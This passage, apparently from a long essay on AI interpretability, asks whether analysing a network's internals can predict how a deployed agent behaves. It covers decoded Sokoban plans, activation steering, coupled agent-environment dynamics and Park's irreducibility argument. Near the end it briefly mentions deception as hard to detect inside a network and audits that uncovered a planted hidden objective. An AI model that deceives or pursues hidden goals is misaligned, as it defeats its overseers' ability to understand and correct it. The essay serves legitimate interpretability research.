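| Row 2 | | box ↓ | | |
| Row 3 | | ↓ | | |
| Row 4 | | → | → | target |

The plan is to push the box down twice and then right twice. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the network copies the box-down pattern, shifted up one square, into an agent-down channel. That channel is then active in rows 1 and 2 of column 2. Another group of channels picks out the direction active at the agent's square, which is "down". A further group spreads this signal across the board, and the output layer selects the move.

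After the move, the agent is in row 2 and the box in row 3. The new observation cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out, and the process repeats. Once the box reaches row 4, the agent has to walk around it before pushing it right.

| Move | Agent's action | Position of the box afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | Row 3, column 2 |
| 2 | Down | Row 4, column 2 |
| 3 | Left | Row 4, column 2 |
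| 4 | Down | Row 4, column 2 |
| 5 | Right | Row 4, column 3 |
| 6 | Right | Row 4, column 4 (target) |

Anyone who knows the rules can derive all six moves from the four arrows before the agent moves. The route comes from the activations, and the rules of the game (T in the first section) are simple enough to apply by hand.

### Editing the plan

If the network acts on these activations, changing them should change the agent's route. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels, made by rotating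 and reflecting 25 designs, alongside the rates for random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent take the other one. The probe vectors worked much more often. The agent could not solve any of 200 levels with the corridor trap without extra time. Similar edits, which added a representation of the correct first push or of the agent's step into the corridor, enabled it to solve some of them.

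Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits to their channels with edits along probe directions. Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The probes put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, which doesn't harm prediction but makes interventions less effective. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 plan channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

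Their account of the mechanism also led to a prediction that records of normal play would not suggest, since the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. If routes grow one square at a time and the agent takes the first to connect, it should take a longer route when enough of that route is already in place. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares by writing both into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it took the shorter one.

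Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained even though its plans can be decoded. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers do not know what triggers the switch. Moving its starting position by one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

### The maze agent of 2023

An earlier experiment showed that researchers could redirect an agent by editing its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that navigates mazes to reach cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. They could draw the agent towards a chosen square by setting a single activation in one of these channels to a positive value.

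The researchers measured the effect by calculating the normalised probability that the edited network assigned to the path to each open square. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that they had not found. The effect also weakened in larger mazes.

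These edits changed where the agent was heading but did not reveal the route it would take. The Sokoban studies decoded the planned route, compared it with what the agent did in the rest of the level, and described how the network's weights construct it.

### Cycles that include the environment

A Sokoban plan is useful because it leads to a definite end. Other agents repeat a task indefinitely, so the question is which pattern of behaviour they will settle into. Li and colleagues (2026) study this question in recurrent networks, using the joint state (e(t), h(t)) described in the first section.

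In their maze task, the agent sees only the 3×3 squares around it. When it reaches the goal, the researchers return it to the start but leave its memory intact, so it can use what it learned earlier. After some exploration, it repeats the same path, and its memory also traces a closed loop. The researchers call this a limit cycle, meaning a path in the joint space that repeats and that the system returns to after a small disturbance.

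The return to the start already forces some repetition. To test how much this explains, the researchers recorded the observations o(1) to o(T) from one repetition and played them over and over to the network, starting from 100,000 random memory states. Many of these states settled into stable loops. A loop can survive in the real maze, however, only if the network's actions are the ones that produce those observations:

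action chosen in state h(t) = a(t), for every t from 1 to T

where a(t) is the action in the original recording. Most of the loops failed this test. The researchers call them "ghost orbits", because they are stable only while somebody keeps replaying the inputs. Suppose the recording comes from a path that turns left at a junction. A ghost orbit might include a right turn there, but the replay would go on showing the corridor to the left. In the real maze, the agent would see a different corridor and leave the loop.

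Studying the network alone, with fixed inputs, would therefore suggest many stable behaviours that can't occur, because the environment determines which are possible. This is good evidence for including the environment in the analysis, but far from enough to show that joint analysis is the only valid kind. The test also starts from a recording of successful behaviour, so it can confirm that a cycle sustains itself but does not predict which path the agent will find in a new maze.

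The contents of the agent's memory help predict how quickly it will settle. An agent with an empty memory usually needed about 250 steps. When Li and colleagues gave it the memory of an agent that had already learned the maze, it needed about 50. They then identified the directions in memory that correlated most closely with the shapes of the agent's paths. The agent kept its advantage when they randomised everything except those directions, and lost it when they randomised only those directions.

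### Robot control models

Robots, like game-playing agents, repeatedly observe and act, but their surroundings are less orderly. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs movements. Research on the internals of these models is recent. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that three influential robot-learning systems from 2023, RT-1, Diffusion Policy and ALOHA, were introduced without any analysis of their internal representations.

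In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues changed the behaviour of two robot-control models by altering their activations, without further training. They tested OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulated environment, and π0 on a UR5, a physical robot arm.

Researchers have mostly steered or decoded simple physical features. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites work that used steering vectors from a model's MLP layers to change a robot's speed and height, and other work that used linear probes on OpenVLA to recover movement targets and the spatial relations between objects. Its own method uses features chosen in advance, so researchers can compare each reading with a known true value. They cannot do this with the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder.

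Standard tools also need adapting to these models, which process images, words and the robot's joint positions in one sequence. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study of five models in which averaging activations over the sequence destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though reconstruction scores were still good. The paper itself uses activation patching to examine how two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, respond when their instructions change.

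The robot-arm results are weaker evidence for prediction than the Sokoban results. A vector that makes an arm move faster shows that the model's activations affect the arm's speed, but an operator can't use it to predict whether the arm will drop a cup. The nearest equivalent to a decoded Sokoban route is a decoded movement target. To predict failure, researchers would have to compare such targets with what the arm then did, over whole tasks and with objects that slip or roll.

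### Whether success depends on small worlds

The Sokoban and maze agents act in small worlds with known rules, and researchers can check their plans against what happens next. The Sokoban network's activations also have the same layout as the board, so researchers know which activations correspond to which square. The web agent's pages had no such fixed layout, and there was no obvious place in its activations to look for a plan.

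Several experiments relax one of these conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network on boards larger than the 10×10 ones it had trained on, using a substitute for its final layers, which only fit the original size. On one zigzag design, the network solved boards up to 15×15 and failed on anything larger because activation in the plan channels faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 extended the limit to 25×25, but multiplying them by 1.4 left the plan for one 40×40 level stuck in a loop. The network failed outside its training distribution, but the researchers could still interpret its plan there and use it to explain the failure.

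Bush and colleagues changed the board during play. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the decoded plan changed to go around it in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shortcut in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. They also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. These are still grid games, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan in a way that can be decoded.

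Plans are harder to decode when the environment changes by itself. Li and colleagues found that disturbed runs could take much longer to return to a stable pattern in Bossfight and Bigfish, two video games with moving enemies or fish. Playing these games well mostly means reacting to whatever has just appeared, so there is less of a plan to decode.

Predicting behaviour from an agent's internals is also less necessary in small worlds, because running the agent on a copy of the level shows exactly what it will do. Decoding plans would be more useful where nobody can copy the environment, such as a live shop. It could still be tested there. The labels for the Sokoban probes came from the agent's later actions, and a company could take similar labels from its records of real orders. But the agent would need to plan several steps ahead, and the shop would have to let it carry out the plan. A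 decoded plan to buy a particular chair could predict that the agent will try to buy it, but not whether the chair will still be in stock.

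## The argument that network and environment are one system

Researchers could predict the Sokoban agent's moves by combining two things they had studied separately, its decoded plan and the rules of the game. A school of cognitive science that took shape in the 1990s questions this approach. Its members treat behaviour as a property of the system that an agent and its environment form, and some deny that this system can be divided into parts. If they are right, even a complete account of a network's weights and activations might reveal little about what it will do in deployment.

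### Coupled systems

A dynamical system is a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time. Two such systems are coupled if the state of each affects how the other changes. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled an agent and its environment as coupled systems that, in general, jointly produce the agent's behaviour. The two recurrences in the first section are coupled in this way through the observation o(t) and the action a(t).

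In the same year, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case with the governor that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, so van Gelder argued that it is a mistake to look for separate steps in which the governor measures the speed, calculates a correction and applies it. He suggested that minds might work similarly.

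Even so, an engineer can learn a lot from the governor alone. Suppose someone disconnects the arms from the valve and runs the engine at a constant speed ω. Above a minimum speed, the arms settle at the angle θ from the vertical where the outward push of the rotation balances gravity:

cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and n is the gearing between engine and spindle. This gives the arms' resting position for every speed. It does not show whether the connected machine will run steadily or keep swinging between too fast and too slow, because that also depends on friction in the hinges and how the engine responds to the valve.

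In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summed up the wider view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. This claim has little predictive content on its own, since an ordinary computer program also fits the definition of a dynamical system. Beer's *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* similarly describes the bare mathematical idea as too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything. The argument against internal analysis therefore has to rest on the effects of coupling between the network and its environment.

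### A two-variable example

Let n be how enthusiastic a chatbot's replies are and e how convinced a user is of some theory, both measured from their normal levels. Left alone, each fades to 0.9 of its previous value at every step. When the two are in conversation, each also affects the other:

n(t+1) = 0.9 n(t) + 0.2 e(t)

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + b n(t)

Encouragement makes the user more convinced if b is 0.2 and suspicious if b is −0.2. The table gives the chatbot's enthusiasm when it starts at 1 and the user starts at 0.

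| Step | Chatbot alone | User encouraged (b = 0.2) | User made suspicious (b = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.31 | −0.26 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 3.36 | −0.07 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 8.72 | 0.08 |

With the encouraged user, adding and subtracting the two equations shows that the sum n + e is multiplied by 1.1 at every step and the difference n − e by 0.7. The sum therefore grows without limit, while the difference soon becomes negligible. With the suspicious user, the corresponding multipliers are the complex numbers 0.9 + 0.2i and 0.9 − 0.2i. Their size is √(0.9² + 0.2²), or about 0.92, so the disturbance shrinks by about 8% per step. The imaginary parts make it oscillate as it shrinks, and each full cycle takes about 29 steps.

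The chatbot's equation is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the chatbot's enthusiasm would keep growing or die away. Testing the chatbot on its own would suggest the wrong answer for the encouraged user. This part of the argument for coupling is correct, and it applies to any network whose outputs affect its inputs.

But the calculation used only separate facts about the chatbot, the user and the connection between them. Nobody had to observe the two together first. The chatbot's equation even supports a prediction about users nobody has met. For any value of b, the joint rates are

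0.9 ± √(0.2b)

so if the user's own conviction also fades at 0.9, the conversation will run away whenever b is above 0.05. A suspicious user would have to react much more strongly, with b below −0.95, before the swings grew instead of shrinking. Internal analysis could supply the chatbot's half of such a forecast. The value of b has to come from studying users.

### Two agents with one neuron each

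*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) uses a simulation to show that coupling can change a network more fundamentally. Two round agents move about an empty plane, and simulated evolution rewarded them for getting close to each other and staying there. Each agent began with three neurons. The researchers removed two, one at a time, letting the agents evolve again after each removal, and found that a single neuron was enough for the task.

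The agents interact in a loop:

1. Each agent emits a constant sound. The other agent hears it through two sensors, and the sound is louder at short range and fainter when it has to pass through the listener's body.
2. The sensors feed the listener's neuron, whose state s changes according to τ ds/dt = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I. Here I is the input from the sensors, w is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and τ and θ are constants.
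3. The neuron's output sets the speed of one motor, while the other motor runs at a constant speed.
4. The motors move and turn the body, which changes what both agents hear. If the bodies collide, they swap velocities for an instant.

In isolation and with a constant input, such a neuron can only settle to a steady value. To oscillate, s would have to rise and fall through the same values, but the neuron's rule gives only one direction of change for each value of s. A smooth continuous system needs at least two variables to oscillate and at least three to be chaotic, meaning that it never repeats and that tiny differences between runs grow.

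When the agents are together, they spiral towards each other and collide repeatedly, and their neurons oscillate without repeating exactly. Froese and colleagues ran the simulation for 3,000 time units and calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent of one neuron's activity, which is the average exponential rate at which near-identical runs separate. The exponent was 0.091, a sign of mild chaos. For the isolated neuron it was −0.414, so differences die out. The coupled neuron's activity also behaved like that of a system with three variables.

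The neural activity depended on the agents' bodies colliding. When the researchers let the agents pass through each other, the activity was the same as before until about 175 units of time, when the agents had first collided in the original run. The agents then came to rest exactly on top of each other, and both neurons settled to constant values.

Froese and colleagues conclude that the neuron becomes a different kind of dynamical system when it has a body and a partner, and that the interaction is part of its extra complexity. They distinguish this from an earlier result of Beer's, in which a regular outside signal made a two-neuron network chaotic. That signal did not depend on the network, so they do not count it as part of the system. Their own model is a closed loop, in which each agent's input depends on its earlier output.

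The experiment shows the risk of studying a network with its inputs switched off, but it does not show that the neuron follows a different rule once it is coupled. The equation in step 2 holds throughout, and the isolated neuron lacks only a changing input. If someone recorded the sounds that reached the neuron in the coupled run and replayed them to it from the same starting state, its activity would be exactly the same, including the chaos. The replay would fail only if something made the neuron act differently, as with the ghost orbits in the previous section.

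The chaos is understandable given the rest of the model. Each agent has a neural state, two coordinates and an orientation, so the two agents together have eight variables. Froese and colleagues wrote separate rules for neurons, bodies, sound and collisions, and the chaos appeared when they ran them together. They acknowledge that they did not search systematically for other solutions, so nobody knows how typical this pair of agents is.

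### Taking a coupled system apart

Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) studies a single agent in much more detail. The agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it, and has evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and a network of 14 neurons. As an object falls, the agent scans back and forth beneath it, then either centres itself or moves away. It scored about 97% on average over 10,000 random trials.

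Beer maintains that this behaviour is a property only of the coupled system. The distinction between circles and diamonds arises over time from the object's fall, the agent's movement and the network's activity, and the network does not "know" the difference in any ordinary sense. If the object stops falling, the agent just repeats a stereotyped movement that depends on the object's height.

To explain the behaviour, however, Beer studied the parts of the system separately. He first held an object still at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the sideways speed the network would eventually produce. This gave a map of regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away and a central region where it stops. Beer then laid the paths of falling objects over the map. The network takes time to respond to a new input, so the agent overshoots the object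 and turns back, which produces the scanning. A circle ends up in the central region, and the agent stops beneath it. A diamond is wider, which makes the regions where the agent moves away larger, so the agent moves away before it can stop.

The account passed two tests. First, because object width controls the map, Beer could use the map to predict that the agent would mistakenly catch diamonds in certain ranges of width, all wider than any it had met, and to estimate where those ranges would begin. The estimates were fairly accurate. One range ran from about 48 to 55 and another began at about 59, compared with a width of about 42 for an ordinary diamond. Second, Beer predicted from the network's wiring that cutting one connection between two neurons, just as a circle entered the central region on the final scan, would make the agent avoid the circle, and it did.

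These predictions of closed-loop behaviour from a network's response to fixed inputs succeeded, but Beer also needed the observed paths of falling objects, and he calibrated the estimates on the agent's normal catches of circles. Zednik (2011), a philosopher of science, considers Beer's account an ordinary mechanistic explanation, in which parts and their activities produce the behaviour.

How well such a split works depends on timing. Beer notes that the map of settled responses becomes mathematically rigorous when the network reacts much faster than its inputs change. This agent's network was not fast enough, and Beer needed its moment-by-moment state to explain why it sometimes caught a diamond or missed a circle.

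Timing makes a chatbot easier to separate from its environment than a driving network. The chatbot's input stays fixed while it computes each token, and the user normally waits for the whole reply, whereas a car keeps moving while its network processes the last image. For a chatbot, describing the user is harder than accounting for timing.

### What nonlinearity changes

The two-variable example is linear, meaning that doubling the starting values doubles everything that follows. Real networks are not, and neither are users. Suppose the effect of each side on the other levels off, so that the equations become

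n(t+1) = 0.9 n(t) + 0.2 tanh(e(t))

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) + 0.2 tanh(n(t))

The function tanh is close to its input for small values but always stays between −1 and 1. Near zero, the system still grows by about 10% per step. Further out, the growth stops, and both variables settle at about 1.92. If the chatbot starts at −1 instead of 1, they settle at about −1.92, so the same two parts now have two possible end states, depending on where they start. Somebody who studied only small disturbances would correctly predict that they grow, but not where they settle.

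With more variables, a nonlinear system can also be chaotic. Small errors in the description of the network or environment then grow until a detailed forecast is useless, although it may still be possible to predict how often something happens. There is usually no simple formula for the outcome either. The next section covers the argument that some systems can't be predicted any faster than by simulating every step.

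Researchers can still describe the parts separately. Of the two equations above, one describes the chatbot and the other describes the user, and a few lines of code are enough to find both end states. Discussions of coupling often treat two different claims as one. The first is that researchers must study network and environment together to predict behaviour. The second is that no description of the network on its own remains true once it is connected to an environment.

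The first claim is right whenever there is significant feedback, even if the system is linear. Beer makes this claim in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, calling the whole brain-body-environment system the "proper unit of analysis" for the mechanisms of behaviour. The second claim is false for every model in this section, because the researchers specified each part by its own equations, and those equations still held after coupling.

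The second claim is more plausible for brains, whose connections change with experience, but work on isolated parts is useful even there. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* that the interaction of brain, body and environment produces behaviours "that no isolated subsystem predicts". For example, sensory feedback changes a movement while an animal is making it. But they also say that data from isolated parts constrain a model of the whole, and they propose training such models on both open-loop and closed-loop data. A deployed network with fixed weights is a simpler case than an animal's brain, because f stays the same whatever the network is connected to.

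### Whether the environment is part of the mind

Froese and colleagues were mainly trying to settle a dispute in philosophy. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can extend beyond the head. If a man named Otto relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory, the notebook may be part of his mind. Clark's conditions are that the person reliably has the notebook to hand and routinely uses it, trusts its contents more or less automatically, and can easily find information in it.

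Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of this idea. Their paper *The bounds of cognition* (2001) accepts that cognition could extend outside the head but finds no good argument that it currently does. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of a cognitive system because it interacts with one. Nerve cells interact closely with the muscles they control, for example, but are not parts of those muscles. Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, so that it can be used to decide what belongs to a mind. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of a stop sign, does not come from social convention. They admit that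 psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

One reply, which Froese and colleagues quote from the philosopher Anthony Chemero, is that the inference is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear, because a nonlinearly coupled agent and environment form a "nondecomposable system". Froese and colleagues intend their one-neuron agents to support this. The neuron's activity is chaotic, which it could not be in isolation, and the input that makes the chaos possible depends on the neuron's own output.

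Whether the feedback is linear seems to be the wrong test of whether the environment is part of the mind. In the linear example with the encouraged user, the growing quantity was n + e, a joint property of the chatbot and the user, and neither could grow without the other. If such joint properties are enough to make the environment part of the mind, then linear feedback is enough, and if they aren't, it is unclear why chaos should make the difference. Froese and colleagues partly address this by requiring dependence in both directions, but nerve and muscle may also meet that condition, since muscles send signals back to the nervous system. Adams and Aizawa would still ask what makes the combined process cognitive, which can't be determined from a Lyapunov exponent.

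Whether the mind includes parts of the environment does not settle what anyone can predict. If Adams and Aizawa are right that a pencil is never part of a mathematician's mind, whether the mathematician finishes a long multiplication may still depend on having one, so a forecast that ignores the pencil will often be wrong. If Chemero is right instead, someone who knows how the mathematician works and what the pencil does can still combine that knowledge to make a forecast.

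The boundary between network and environment is partly a matter of choice. In *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, Jaeger (2020) gives the example of human vision, where the input could begin at the light-sensitive molecules in the eye or at the signals in the optic nerve. Similarly, if a shopping agent saves notes to a file and reads them later, a developer can treat the file as part of the agent's memory or as part of its environment. The predicted clicks will be the same either way, but leaving the file out of the model altogether would be a mistake.

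### Learning in a closed loop

Weights change during training, so the loop between network and environment can affect the network itself. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained two recurrent networks that started with identical weights. Each had 100 neurons and had to learn to bring a moving mass to rest at a target by pushing it, given the mass's position but not its velocity.

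The closed-loop network learned by controlling the mass, so each push changed the next position it received. During training, the open-loop network received random inputs, which its outputs did not affect, and learned to imitate the outputs of a third network that had already mastered the task. Ger and Barak regularly tested both networks by having them control the mass.

Both networks improved at first. The closed-loop network then made little progress for a long time before improving again. The open-loop network's control of the mass broke down sharply and later recovered. Its imitation error changed only slightly during the recovery, so that error gave little indication of how well the network would control the mass. Over all of training, the imitation error fell by a factor of about ten, while the same network's error in the closed-loop test fell by a factor of about 10,000. By the end,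 the two networks controlled the mass in similar ways.

Control is hard at first because pushing against the mass's position alone does not settle it. At each step of this task, the mass's velocity is added to its position, and the push is added to its velocity. If the controller applies only a force of −0.04 times the position, the joint rates are 1 ± 0.2i. Their size is about 1.02, so the mass swings a little further past the target each time, and over the 50 steps of a training episode the swings become about 2.7 times as large. If the controller also applies a force of −0.3 times the velocity, the size falls to about 0.86 and the mass settles.

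The closed-loop network went through the same stages. It first learned to push against the position, which reduced its error within an episode but left the joint system unstable. During the plateau, it developed an internal estimate of velocity from the positions it had received. The plateau ended when the joint system's rates fell below 1 in magnitude, and the network then refined its control. Ger and Barak found that short episodes favoured immediate improvement and long ones favoured stability, and that the conflict between the two slowed learning.

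Explaining the stages required tracking the rates of the joint system, not just those of the network. The joint system's matrix has four blocks. One describes how the mass moves by itself, another how the network's state changes by itself, and the other two how each affects the other. This is a larger version of the two-variable example, and it shows again that a joint analysis can use separate descriptions of the parts.

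The mathematical theory assumes linear networks with very simple internal connections, although the original comparison used nonlinear ones. Ger and Barak also found the open-loop breakdown in a harder task, in which networks had to make a cursor follow a path that combined slow and fast movements. The closed-loop networks learned the slow movements first, as people did in an earlier experiment with the same task.

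Language models learn in both ways. They first learn to predict existing text, which is open-loop training, and many then practise tasks with tools, where their actions affect what they read next. Ger and Barak did not study language models, so it is unknown whether these models go through a similar breakdown. If they do, two versions of a model could score almost equally well on saved shop pages but differ greatly in how often they recover from a wrong click. To predict how either version will behave, a developer would need to study its current weights together with the shop, but not its training history.

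## The argument that only running the system can predict it

Separate descriptions of a network and its environment are enough to predict what the two will do together if the result can be calculated. In the previous section, the calculation took a few lines of algebra or code. For a large model with real users, it might take as much computation as running the whole system, in which case knowing the network's internals would save no computation. Peter Park (2022) argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that this is plausibly true of advanced AI.

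### Park's argument

Park has a research background in biology and social science, and much of the argument is an analogy with ecosystems:

1. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that no simplified model can give their future state without going through the steps in between. The solar system is not like this. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without waiting for the planets to move.
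2. Ecosystems often are irreducible. Nobody can list in advance which features of a habitat will matter, many species interact, and organisms create situations that did not exist before.
3. A very capable AI and its environment plausibly resemble an ecosystem in these respects, because training, like evolution, produces complicated structures that nobody designed.
4. Even if researchers could fully specify the environment, the most efficient way to predict the AI would therefore be to run it in exactly that environment. Its internal data would offer no shortcut.
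5. In practice, nobody fully knows the deployment environment beforehand. Only simple, coarse models have a realistic chance of remaining valid there, and they predict only a few things.

Park takes the account of ecosystems from a paper by Beckage and colleagues, who use a forest to illustrate coarse prediction. Ecologists may not be able to predict which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy, but they can roughly predict the mix of species in the whole forest. The forecast that sellers will add badges if the shopping agent favours them is similarly coarse because it does not depend on any particular click.

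### An automaton with a shortcut and one without

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on (1) or off (0), that all update at once by the same rule. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Under Rule 30, a cell is on at the next step if its left neighbour is on and both the cell and its right neighbour are off, or if its left neighbour is off and at least one of the other two is on. In the table, both rules start with a single cell on.

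| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000010000` | `000010000` |
| 1 | `000101000` | `000111000` |
| 2 | `001000100` | `001100100` |
| 3 | `010101010` | `011011110` |
| 4 | `100000001` | `110010001` |

Rule 90 has a shortcut that gives any later row without calculating the rows in between. Let x be a cell's distance to the right of the starting cell, with negative numbers for cells to the left. After t steps, a cell no more than t places away is on exactly when t + x is even and the number of ways to choose (t + x)/2 items from t is odd. When t is a power of two, only the two cells t places from the start meet both conditions. After 1,024 steps, for example, the only cells on are those 1,024 places to either side of the start.

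Rule 30 appears to have no such formula for its middle cells, which look random, and it is a standard candidate for an irreducible system. Unlike the chaos in the previous section, this obstacle does not depend on errors. A forecaster who knows the rule and the starting row exactly still has to calculate every row.

Park does not prove that any neural network is irreducible in this sense. The claim rests on the comparison with biology.

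### Exact paths and general properties

Even for Rule 30, some predictions are easy. The cell just beyond the left end of the pattern is off, with an off cell to its left and an on cell to its right, so the rule turns it on. The rule also turns on the cell just beyond the right end, so the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step. The cell 1,000 places to the right of the starting cell will therefore stay off until it turns on at step 1,000, and the row will never go blank.

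Running the automaton could not establish that last claim, because a million rows without a blank one would show only that it had not happened yet. A short argument from the rule can establish claims of the form "never does X", even though no amount of running can.

The shopping agent could have properties like this too. If the payment software rejects every order above $150, the agent will never spend more than that on one order, however unpredictable its clicks are. Park recommends simple safeguards of this kind, such as limiting the actions available to an AI. But the guarantee comes from the payment software and doesn't require looking inside the network.

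Other "never" claims can't be settled by a general method. Some cellular automata can run any computer program, and for those, no single method can decide for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear. Irreducibility of the exact path therefore implies very little about whether a particular property is predictable, which depends on the property and on how the network produces it.

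### Foreseeing the win without the moves

In the main reply in the comments on Park's essay, a commenter whom Park addresses as Erik argues that detailed knowledge of a network can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, if researchers found that an unfamiliar network searches through future positions and gives the highest values to those where it is clearly winning, they could guess, before it had played a game, that it would play well.

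Park answers that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly. Deception, for example, may be a simple pattern in behaviour but depend on many small details inside the network. Park compares this with genetics. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but gave them a drive for sex, which contraception lets people satisfy without having children. Scientists learned this almost entirely by observing behaviour and still know little about which genes produce the drive.

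This answer is about how hard the research is, which irreducibility does not determine. A commenter named Beth objected that people predict each other well from goals, habits and knowledge, although brains are at least as complicated as networks. Park agreed, and said the main point had been that it is difficult to identify intentions from a brain. In another reply, Park described the rate of useful findings from interpretability as "slow, not zero". This leaves a forecast about the speed of research, which is a much weaker claim than that no shortcut exists.

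Park supports the forecast by citing what Park considers the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its parts. Commenters replied that networks are far easier to study than brains, partly because researchers can repeat an experiment on identical copies. Another commenter pointed out that predictability is a matter of degree. Coarse models work well in chemistry and badly in ecology, and networks are complex like ecosystems, but experiments on them repeat reliably, as they do in chemistry.

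The experiments in earlier sections suggest that whether internal analysis predicts behaviour varies between networks. A simple probe could predict much of the Sokoban agent's route, but no comparably simple description explained why the web agent invented search boxes.

The point about unknown environments does not depend on irreducibility, and it is harder to answer. Park gives the example of a world in which somebody has broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Researchers with merely human abilities could not create that world to test an AI in it. However, this is as much a problem for running the system as for studying its internals, since nobody can run an AI in an exact copy of an environment they do not know. Internal analysis may even have an advantage, because it can sometimes identify the rule a network follows before the network receives an input that would reveal it, as with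 the parenthesis networks.

### The case from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on irreducibility. They criticise attempts to explain a model's behaviour through specific neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists try to measure what every neuron contributes to a decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should begin with the higher-level properties of large networks, partly because these networks consist of huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections.

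Proponents of this view argue mainly that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation may be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. The explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

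This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation that people can read. It is less convincing as an argument against prediction, because a short explanation of one property, such as the growth of Rule 30's pattern, can be exact even when the whole system is too complicated to summarise. The point about unusual cases still matters, because an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of a chatbot's answers may not cover the one in 10,000 that causes serious harm.

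One way to avoid the problem is to give up on explanations that people can read. The Alignment Research Center, which works on preventing AI systems from acting against human interests, takes this approach. In its *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm will use it to calculate how the network behaves.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's past results. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". That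 now looks too strong, given the decoded Sokoban plans and the audits in which activation-reading tools helped uncover a planted objective. But the CHIVE results support their doubts about how much such tools add in ordinary cases.

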